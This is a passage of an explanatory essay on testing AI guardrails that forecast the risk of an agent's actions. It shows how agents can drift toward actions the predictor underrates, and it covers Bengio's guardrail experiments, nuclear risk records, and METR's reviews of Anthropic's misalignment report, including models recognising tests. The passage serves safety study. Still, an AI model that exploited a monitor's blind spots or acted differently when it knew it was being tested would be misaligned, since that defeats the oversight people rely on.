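A test on all 1,000 actions would not reveal this. The predictor would seem slightly too cautious, because its forecasts would average about 1.6 times the true risk. The average is too high because the overestimates are larger in absolute terms than the underestimates.

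Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions in which the winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 averaged $10.01. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error in the winner's estimate from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. In the example, the regret is zero because every action is equally risky, but the company's estimate of the risk is 25 times too low.

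An agent can favour actions whose risks the predictor underestimates even without access to the forecasts. If both learned from the same incident reports, they will often underestimate the risks of the same actions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the agent's preferences and the predictor's underestimates, the forecast for the agent's top choice among 1,000 actions is typically too low by a factor of 5. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 2, and with no correlation there is no bias.

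A guardrail also selects actions, even if the agent proposes only one, because it passes only those with a low enough forecast risk. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a candidate that is slightly too poor to accept and whose measurement is right on average. When the measurement is good enough for the candidate to be accepted, it is too favourable by 1.53 standard deviations on average. With the same errors as before, an action with a true risk of 0.27% would pass the 0.1% threshold 16% of the time, and its forecast would then typically be 4.6 times too low.

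### When a correct posterior removes the bias

*Decision System Engineering* attributes the curse to an evaluator who does not consider that the option was chosen because it scored best. A better evaluator would ask how risky an action usually is when its forecast risk is the lowest of 1,000.

The answer depends on how much the true risks differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula, which for forecasts in log units becomes

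average understatement = (1 − h) × s × k

Here s is the standard deviation of the forecasts, h is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in risk, and k is how many standard deviations the lowest forecast is expected to fall below the middle one (3.24 for 1,000 actions). Suppose the true risks vary as much as the errors do, so that h is 0.5 and s is 1.41. The lowest forecast is then typically 98 times lower than the middle one, while the action's true risk is only 10 times lower. The action is safer, but the forecast exaggerates how much safer.

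A correct posterior would account for this by moving each forecast halfway towards the group's average on the logarithmic scale. That turns the factor of 98 into a factor of 10, which matches the truth. In the first example, where all the actions are equally risky, the posterior would give them all the same forecast, so none would be lowest. Choosing the lowest forecast creates no bias here because the posterior has already used all the information the choice depends on. If the agent has information that the predictor lacks, the agent's choice is further evidence, which the posterior must also include.

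The bias returns if the company derives the correction from one population of actions and the agent chooses from another. Suppose the company used a varied set of test actions and learned to move each forecast halfway, in log units, towards their average risk, but the agent's 1,000 candidates are minor variations on one command and all carry that average risk. The correction then removes only half the error in the lowest forecast, leaving it 5 times too low. If the candidates are instead all ten times as risky as the average test action, the correction pulls their forecasts towards an average that is too low, and the lowest is 16 times too low.

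### Errors that a second model shares

The company might use a second predictor, trained on separate data, to reassess whichever action the agent chooses. This removes the bias if the first predictor's errors are random noise, because the second predictor won't repeat them, but any errors the two predictors share will remain. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the second predictor's forecast for the action that the first rated safest of 1,000 is still typically 13 times too low.

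*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can happen even if the models are accurate, stable and calibrated on data from random decisions. In one example, the benefit of a setting rises steadily from 0 until the setting is almost 1, then falls sharply to zero at 1. If the fall starts at 0.99, the best-fitting straight line through zero has a mean squared error of only 0.3% of the squared maximum benefit. But the line predicts the greatest benefit at 1, where there is none. A second model fitted to fresh data would give the same line, so checking the choice against it would not reveal the error.

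They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, which governments have tried to improve by predicting where each person is likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method, which uses a model to estimate what would have happened under other assignments, still produced estimates of employment gains of around 60%. They reviewed 55 papers on data-driven decisions in one management journal and found that 53 relied on a method of this kind.

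If past decisions were random, a researcher can avoid the problem by using only the cases in which the past decision matches the one the new rule would make, weighted as in the random release of blocked actions. But few cases match when there are many possible decisions. The company therefore needs outcomes for the actions its agent chooses, and a second opinion from a similar model cannot replace them.

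### An experiment with exploding bandits

In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on an agent whose goal led it towards danger. The agent played a game with 10 possible actions and up to 25 steps. It could see 10 yes-or-no features of each action, and a hidden rule determined which features raised the payoff. Payoffs also varied randomly. Any payoff above a set limit caused an explosion and ended the game. The most rewarding actions were therefore also the most dangerous, which imitated a conflict between profit and safety.

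With only 1,024 possible rules, the software could update the probability of each after every payoff. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games and compared four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Harm probability used |
|---|---|
| Posterior average | The average over all rules, weighted by their probability |
| Single cautious theory | The prediction of the rule with the highest product of probability and predicted harm |
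| Cautious shortlist | The highest prediction of any rule on a shortlist of plausible ones |
| Perfect knowledge | The prediction of the true rule, which no real guardrail would know |

A setting, α, controlled the length of the shortlist. A rule stayed on the list if its probability was at least α times the combined probability of that rule and all the more probable ones. With α near 0, the list was long and the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α near 1, the list contained little more than the most probable rule, the guardrail blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average. The single cautious theory was about as restrictive as a long shortlist, although the game violated the assumptions behind it.

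Bengio and colleagues then checked how often the shortlist's highest prediction was at least as high as the true risk, as a cautious bound should be. At permissive settings, the bound held often overall, and much more often than the theorem guaranteed. In this game, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, and for actions with a true risk of 50% the bound was usually too low.

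Part of this is expected, because grouping cases by their true risk makes even calibrated forecasts look too low for the riskiest cases, just as grouping supermarket items by sales made good forecasts look biased. But an upper bound is supposed to hold for dangerous actions too, and a guardrail depends on it most for those actions.

This check used an agent that picked actions at random. An agent that preferred high payoffs would choose dangerous actions more often, so the bound would probably fail on a larger share of its choices. A risk of 50% is also very far from the tail, so the experiment shows that overall figures can mislead but doesn't estimate the error for rare catastrophes.

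### World models that prefer the wrong action

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, found a similar problem in world models for simulated robots. They took recorded moves from tasks such as reaching with an arm or pushing a block. From the same starting point, they searched for slightly different actions that the model predicted would end closer to the recorded result than the recorded action would. They found such actions, but when they ran them in the simulator, the actions ended farther from that result. A planner with the recorded result as its goal would therefore have ranked a worse action above the recorded one.

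Ordinary tests of prediction use only the actions in the record, so they miss forecast errors on actions outside the record that an agent might select. Wang and colleagues make a more general point in their survey of world-model safety: the planner's search determines which parts of a model matter most.

The robot study's remedy was a training penalty that applies when the alternatives found by the search have a lower average prediction error than the real actions. The penalty raised the success rate of the stronger of two existing models from 82% to 96% on a strict navigation test, and from 66% to 72% on a strict test of moving a cube. The other model also improved on every test, though in one case only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Collecting more data on the actions found by the search improved later planning more than collecting data on random nearby actions. So a company that can run only a limited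 number of replays may learn most by replaying the actions its agent prefers.

The study used small models, and the errors concerned reaching a goal rather than avoiding harm. It is good evidence that the problem exists, but the problem could be much larger or smaller in a guardrail for computer agents.

### Flagging unfamiliar situations

The agent also tends to select unfamiliar actions, because the predictor's errors are largest on them. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 equally risky actions are unfamiliar, and that the predictor's errors on these have a standard deviation of three log units instead of one. The lowest forecast will then be for one of those 50 more than 99% of the time, and it will typically be about 850 times too low.

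One response is to treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does for robots. In the paper's example, a simulated car must avoid two areas, but the world model's training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. A safety filter that relied on the model would not have detected the danger.

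Seo and colleagues check whether the combination of situation and action is familiar, because the predicted image looked normal and checking the outcome alone would not have helped. They train several predictors on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ, after subtracting the randomness that each one predicts. If the difference exceeds a limit, the filter treats the step as a failure and steers the robot towards familiar situations. This prevented failures that the training data did not cover, in simulations and on a real robot arm, including in a game of Jenga.

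Conformal prediction sets the limit by using held-out cases to choose a cutoff with a known error rate. With 999 familiar cases and a 95% target, the limit is the 950th-lowest disagreement score. A new case of a familiar kind then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the limit. If all of the company's 2,740 actions a day were familiar, the filter would wrongly flag about 137 of them.

This guarantee covers only false flags. The share of unfamiliar actions the filter will catch remains unknown, because the held-out cases contain none and predictors trained on the same data can agree on the same mistake. The guarantee also holds only if the new familiar cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, which may stop being true when an agent chooses the actions. The company can measure the catch rate for some hazards with the test from the previous section, in which it withheld every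 run with shared storage from the training data. If the filter doesn't flag shared storage in that test, the company has little reason to trust it for other unfamiliar systems.

The guardrail could also be stricter in unfamiliar cases. In their paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating the Predictor's error, so that the threshold can be set more cautiously where that error is likely to be large.

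### A test on the agent's own proposals

The company should therefore test the predictor on proposals its deployed agent makes during ordinary work. A list of commands written by engineers would have different errors. Proposals from an obviously staged task may also be unrepresentative, because language models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that, in 43% of audit transcripts, its model Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that such awareness had influenced a choice.

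For each job, the company saves the agent's choice, the alternatives it considered and its order of preference. If the agent doesn't list alternatives, engineers can collect them by running it several times on the same job. They also record the unfamiliarity score and whether the guardrail had blocked an earlier proposal for that job. They then use replays and random releases to get outcomes, including those that blocking would otherwise hide.

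Suppose the company takes 1,000 jobs and replays two actions for each, the agent's choice and a random alternative. It runs every action 40 times in its simulator. The results might be:

| Replayed actions | Losses forecast | Losses seen |
|---|---|---|
| Random alternatives, familiar | 18 | 20 |
| Random alternatives, unfamiliar | 2 | 5 |
| Agent's choices, familiar | 6 | 11 |
| Agent's choices, unfamiliar | 2 | 31 |

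In this invented case, the predictor forecast 20 losses on the random alternatives and 25 happened, a difference that chance could explain. On the agent's choices, it forecast 8 losses and 42 happened. The agent's choices were riskier than the random alternatives, although their forecasts were lower, and most of the losses above the forecast came from unfamiliar actions.

The company has to choose the groups before it sees the results. It should also check that the losses come from many different jobs. Forty runs of one action all test the same forecast, so 31 losses from that action would reveal only one error. Comparing the agent's first proposals with those it made after a block is also useful. If the predictor understates the risk much more in the second group, the agent's revisions are favouring the predictor's errors.

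The company might respond by multiplying the forecasts for unfamiliar choices by 15. But the guardrail would then block different actions and the agent would propose new ones, so the measured factor might no longer apply. The company would need to test the corrected predictor again on the new proposals.

Any other change to either model does too, because a new predictor makes different errors and a new agent searches differently. In the example at the start of this section, replacing an agent that compares 10 alternatives with one that compares 1,000 would increase the typical understatement from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 25, even with the same predictor.

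### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

Training also selects one predictor from an enormous number of possible ones. The safety theorem for the Scientist AI depends on the argument, introduced in the first section, that training is very unlikely to select a dangerous one, because a complicated harm would require many coordinated errors that training never rewards. Bengio and colleagues claim that R, the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with about the same training loss, is small. The loss limits the total error, but that error could lie in a vast number of places, nearly all of them irrelevant to the harm.

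The argument for this claim is geometrical. If a Predictor can be wrong in d independent directions, and the harm requires coordinated errors in far fewer of them, the share of dangerous Predictors shrinks exponentially as d grows.

The argument doesn't apply to scattered errors in the tail, which can be common among predictors with similar losses. The 100 wind-forecasting networks described earlier had nearly identical scores, yet some were badly calibrated for strong winds.

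Scattered errors may be enough to cause harm if an agent selects among them. In the chatbot illustration from the first section, a harm required 10,000 errors with a probability of 1 in 100 each, so the probability of all of them was 10 to the power of minus 20,000. Suppose the agent has 1,000 equally suitable alternatives at each of the 10,000 turns, and the Predictor independently understates the risk of 1% of them. The probability that every turn offers at least one understated alternative is then about 65%. An agent that favoured low forecasts would tend to choose those alternatives, so the errors could combine without the Predictor coordinating them, which the argument assumes is necessary.

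The calculation assumes independence and 1,000 alternatives. The theorem itself would still be true, but more Predictors would count as dangerous, so R might no longer be small. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work. Their 2024 paper also lists a related open problem, making sure that the agent proposing actions has not learned where the risk estimates are weak.

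A proposed test could show that R is larger than claimed. Researchers would create many Predictors from independent random starting points, sort them into narrow bands by training loss, and search each band for dangerous ones, concentrating on the bands where training usually ends. The bands are needed because the claim is that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss. Finding many in any one band would refute that claim.

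Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can refute the claim but cannot certify it. If researchers trained 300 Predictors and found no dangerous ones, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 1% of Predictors are dangerous. Even that limit holds only if the researchers would recognise every dangerous Predictor, including one whose errors matter only in situations that nobody tried.

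R is also defined by the share of dangerous Predictors before training. A randomly initialised Predictor will almost never have a low loss, so ordinary sampling would find practically no examples in the low-loss bands, which matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting methods from statistical physics that can sample rare energy levels. These methods might produce the missing examples, but researchers would still have to work out which were dangerous.

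## Combining the evidence into a stated probability and a decision

Every test so far relies on assumptions, such as a faithful simulator or independent actions. A company that turns the results into a single probability therefore has to include the chance that its argument is wrong.

### When the argument may be flawed

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

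P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The full probability is then just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1% instead, the full probability is about 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the report's figure to 1 in a trillion would barely change it.

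If a forecast of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower, because the forecast is already close to zero. A flaw in a forecast of 50% could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

With a guardrail, one flaw can affect every action at once. Suppose the company in the running example redesigns its guardrail and brings the mean forecast for released actions down to 1 in 100 million, which fits its 1% yearly limit. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument for this figure is flawed, in which case the true risk is one in a million. The chance of at least one loss in a year is then

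0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 63% ≈ 7%

A year without a loss would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to 4%, and three such years would lower it to about 0.6%. The chance of a loss in the following year would then be about 1.3%, still slightly above the limit.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

One guide is how often similar work turns out to be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers in a large medical database. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of flaws is probably higher, because many serious ones never lead to a retraction. Simple slips are more common, with errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were in rounding or copying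 and need not have changed the conclusions.

The company can also estimate the chance of a flaw piece by piece. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because his theory was incomplete, as nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

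The company might estimate a 2% chance that its theory of how losses arise is wrong, a 5% chance that its simulator is inadequate, and a 3% chance that its analysis has a serious bug. The probability that the argument is sound is then 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 90%.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. One analysis of an American particle collider used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. Most errors wouldn't mean disaster, but the stated figure would be reliable only if the chance of disaster given an error were also tiny.

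These estimates are partly guesses. The risk if the argument is flawed is especially hard to estimate, and Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it was for the Large Hadron Collider. Experts may also disagree about whether an argument has a flaw. Ord and colleagues count neglecting the anthropic shadow as a demonstrated flaw in the earlier collider's safety case, but if Thomas is right, it was not a flaw.

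Leaving out the possibility of a flaw assigns it a probability of zero, which is the least plausible guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people who must choose, with doing nothing as one of the options, cannot avoid using rough probabilities. Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the one-in-a-billion figure should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million raises the average to about 1 in 10 million.

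Independent arguments can reduce the chance of a serious flaw in a safety case. The case that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would be safe had three layers. The black holes should evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped dangerous ones made by cosmic rays. If they could lose their charge, the survival of very dense stars would limit how fast they could grow. A company gets the same benefit by combining simulated runs with real outcomes, but not by combining a predictor and a simulator that both rely on the same incident reports.

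### Predicted and actual nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers have calculated very small accident probabilities for decades, and the world's reactors have now run long enough to check them. The usual measure is core-damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year of one reactor's operation. Safety standards commonly require a frequency below 1 in 10,000. Designers may calculate much lower figures. *Severe Core Damage Frequency and Insights from CANDU® 6*, by Santamaura, Nguyen and colleagues, gives 6.1 in a million for three reactors at Wolsong in South Korea.

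By one count, there have been eight core-damage accidents in a little over 15,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000, we would expect 1.5 accidents, and the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 6,000. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on nuclear risk, counts 11 meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or 1 in 1,300, and estimates that this rate is 10 to 100 times the calculated frequencies.

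The totals depend on what counts as an accident and whether accidents with one cause count separately. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011 after a single tsunami. If a count of eight accidents includes all three meltdowns, treating them as one reduces the count to six. With 1.5 accidents expected, the chance of at least six is about 1 in 220. This is still strong evidence against the predictions, but much weaker than a count of eight would be.

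A more serious difficulty is that the world record combines many designs. Accidents at old reactors don't refute a calculation for an improved one, and the Wolsong figure covers only failures that start inside the plant, so it leaves out tsunamis. But the improved reactors' own record is too short to confirm the calculation. If three reactors run for 30 years without core damage, the rule of three rules out only frequencies above about 1 in 30 per reactor per year.

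One possible reason for low predictions is that analysts multiply the frequency of dangerous events by the chance that the safeguards will be unavailable. In doing so, they may assume that safeguards are as reliable during a dangerous event as at other times. At Fukushima, the tsunami that created the emergency also flooded the backup generators.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, conclude that such calculations are flawed, notably as estimates of overall risk, and should be combined with statistical experience. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the US nuclear regulator after Fukushima, still consider them important for making decisions. Both views are reasonable, because a calculation can show which safeguard to improve even if its total is wrong by a factor of ten. A company with no accident record should take the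 nuclear case as a warning that its own total could be wrong by that much or more, though the error may be a different size for AI.

### Choosing a threshold from costs and losses

Su and colleagues' rule for protecting software components is an example of the cost-loss rule, which weather forecasters use to turn a probability p into a decision. If protection costs C and an unprotected event causes a loss L, the expected cost of going without protection is p × L. It is therefore worth protecting when

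p > C ÷ L

According to NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, the best probability at which to act is equal to this cost-loss ratio.

For the guardrail, protection means blocking the action, and L is the loss that blocking avoids. Suppose a block costs the company $50 in delays and engineers' time, and permanently losing customer data costs $1 million. The threshold should then be 1 in 20,000. The present threshold of 1 in 1,000 would be right only if losing the data cost $50,000.

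The three groups of released actions from the reliability diagram show what a lower threshold would achieve in a year:

| Group | Actions | Mean forecast | Cost of blocking them all | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest forecasts | 3,300 | 1 in 9,900 | $165,000 | $330,000 |
| Middle forecasts | 24,700 | 1 in 74,000 | $1.2 million | $330,000 |
| Lowest forecasts | 970,000 | 1 in 2.9 million | $49 million | $330,000 |

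If the forecasts are right, the company should block the highest group and release the other two. If the forecasts for the middle group are ten times too low, blocking it would cost $1.2 million a year and avoid $3.3 million in losses. The guardrail would still release it, at a net cost of about $2.1 million a year. The same error in the lowest group wouldn't change the decision, because blocking those actions would still cost far more than it saved.

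The company therefore only has to judge whether the chance of a flaw is above or below 30%, assuming the only possible flaw is a tenfold understatement. Blocking the middle group becomes worthwhile when its risk reaches 3.7 times the forecast, and a 30% chance of the flaw raises the average risk to that level. At 10%, the average risk is 1.9 times the forecast, or 1 in 39,000, and releasing the group is still the better choice.

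If a loss cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 1 in 20 million. Even the lowest group's mean forecast is about seven times that, so the rule would block most of the agent's work. The company would do better to reduce the possible loss, for example with a backup that the agent can't reach.

The rule can also show how much a predictor is worth. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) compares the expected cost of acting on a forecast with that of acting on historical frequencies. In the running example, the historical frequency of harm is about 1 in 48,000 proposed actions, which is below the threshold, so a company with no other information would release everything and lose about $21 million a year. If the forecasts are right, the current guardrail reduces the total cost to about $1.1 million, and also blocking the highest group would reduce it to about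 $930,000.

Richardson's *Predictability and Economic Value* introduces the value of forecasts with the cost-loss model but notes the model's obvious limitations. One is that it minimises average cost, while a company may care more about avoiding a ruinous year. Stephenson's *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (2025) examines this difference with an invented hazard that occurs on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average monthly cost was lowest when the forecaster gave false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, but the total cost in an unusually bad month was lowest at 23%.

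Stephenson also shows that if an event becomes rarer and rarer while the cost-loss ratio stays the same, warnings reduce the average cost only if they become much rarer than the event. The guardrail raises 95 alarms per loss and is still worthwhile because a block costs very little compared with a loss.

Some harms have no agreed price, so people set a limit on them directly. Ord and colleagues give the example of a collider accident that would kill 6.5 billion people. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of the accident must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They see no grounds for assuming it is that low without a further argument.

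### A model verification report

Suppose the company's year ends without a permanent loss of data from any released action. It has also replayed each blocked action once in a copy of its systems, and run each action in the highest and middle groups ten times in its simulator. The invented results are:

| Forecasts tested | Evidence | Losses forecast | Losses seen | 95% upper limit on the true risk |
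|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or more | 2,000 replays of blocked actions | 20 | 24 | 1.7 times the forecast |
| Mean of 1 in 9,900 | 33,000 simulated runs | 3.3 | 4 | 2.7 times the forecast |
| Mean of 1 in 74,000 | 247,000 simulated runs | 3.3 | 3 | 2.3 times the forecast |
| Mean of 1 in 2.9 million | 970,000 real actions | 0.33 | 0 | 9 times the forecast |

The limits from replays and simulated runs apply to reality only if the copy and the simulator behave like the company's systems. Real outcomes give a weaker check on the highest and middle groups. Each group had 0.33 losses forecast and none observed, so the true risk in either could be up to nine times the forecast.

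The rest of the report states what the company concludes and when the conclusions stop applying:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| What was forecast | Permanent loss of customer data within 24 hours of an action, under the written definition and default |
| Lowest probability supported | 1 in 320,000, as an average over the lowest group; the evidence does not confirm any lower forecast |
| Dependent losses | The limits assume separate incidents; a clean year allows up to three incidents, each of which could cause many losses |
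| Chance that the argument is flawed | 10%, from the estimates for theory, model and calculations; a tenfold understatement would then be possible |
| Untested cases | Commands to suppliers' systems that the company can't copy, losses that begin after 24 hours, attackers who adapt to the guardrail, and kinds of system missing from the simulator |
| Conditions that void the result | A new predictor or agent, a change to the backups, a failed restoration test, a missed dummy deletion, a rise in unfamiliar actions, or a loss by a route missing from the simulator |
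| Decision | Lower the threshold to 1 in 20,000, send untested cases to an engineer, and repeat the tests on the agent's new proposals |

The lowest supported probability is 1 in 320,000, which is 3 divided by the 970,000 actions in the lowest group. A forecast of 1 in 100 million for one of these actions may be right, but the company has no evidence that distinguishes it from 1 in a million. It doesn't need such evidence for this decision, because the threshold is 1 in 20,000 and the average risk in the lowest group is below that even at the upper limit.

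Even with the lower threshold, the company would far exceed its 1% yearly limit. If the forecasts are right, blocking the highest group only reduces the chance of at least one loss in a year from 63% to about 49%. A better test would not fix this, so the company has to either abandon the limit or change its systems to prevent bad actions from causing a permanent loss.

The decision for the middle group depends on the simulator. With the simulated runs included, the group's estimated risk is at most 2.3 times the forecast, which is below the 3.7 times at which the company should start blocking. With real outcomes alone, the risk could be as high as nine times the forecast. An engineer who doubts the simulator could therefore reasonably disagree with the decision, so the report gives both limits.

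People other than the predictor's developers should try to find flaws in the argument before the company relies on it. Ord and colleagues recommend having others repeat the calculations independently. They also suggest using two teams, one that tries to estimate the risk objectively and one that tries to demonstrate a danger, which take turns criticising each other's work.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

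AI companies have begun to publish risk assessments and let outsiders review them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had as of mid-July. One part assesses the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, in settings where this could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment has gone unnoticed. Anthropic also claims to have considered enough of the ways harm could arise. The report lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic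 believes.

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

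In terms of the formula from Ord and colleagues, the reviewers thought there was a substantial chance that part of Anthropic's argument was flawed, but that catastrophe was unlikely even then because the models weren't capable enough. This is a sound reason to accept a conclusion without accepting the whole argument, but it stops applying as models improve. In the company's verification report, the models becoming too capable would belong among the conditions that void the result, together with the capability test that would detect it.

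A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also cited limited capabilities as part of its reason for agreeing that the risk was low. That review covered the much weaker models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It is little evidence about the newer models, because each increase in capability requires a new judgement about whether the limits still hold.

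Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check the reasoning, but not whether the underlying data supported it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

METR had much more internal data for a separate November assessment of the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

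Neither Anthropic's misalignment assessment nor METR's review of it is a calibration test like the company's. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, and nobody has a set of numerical forecasts to compare with outcomes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the broader criticism that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may only have taught the models to do well on them.
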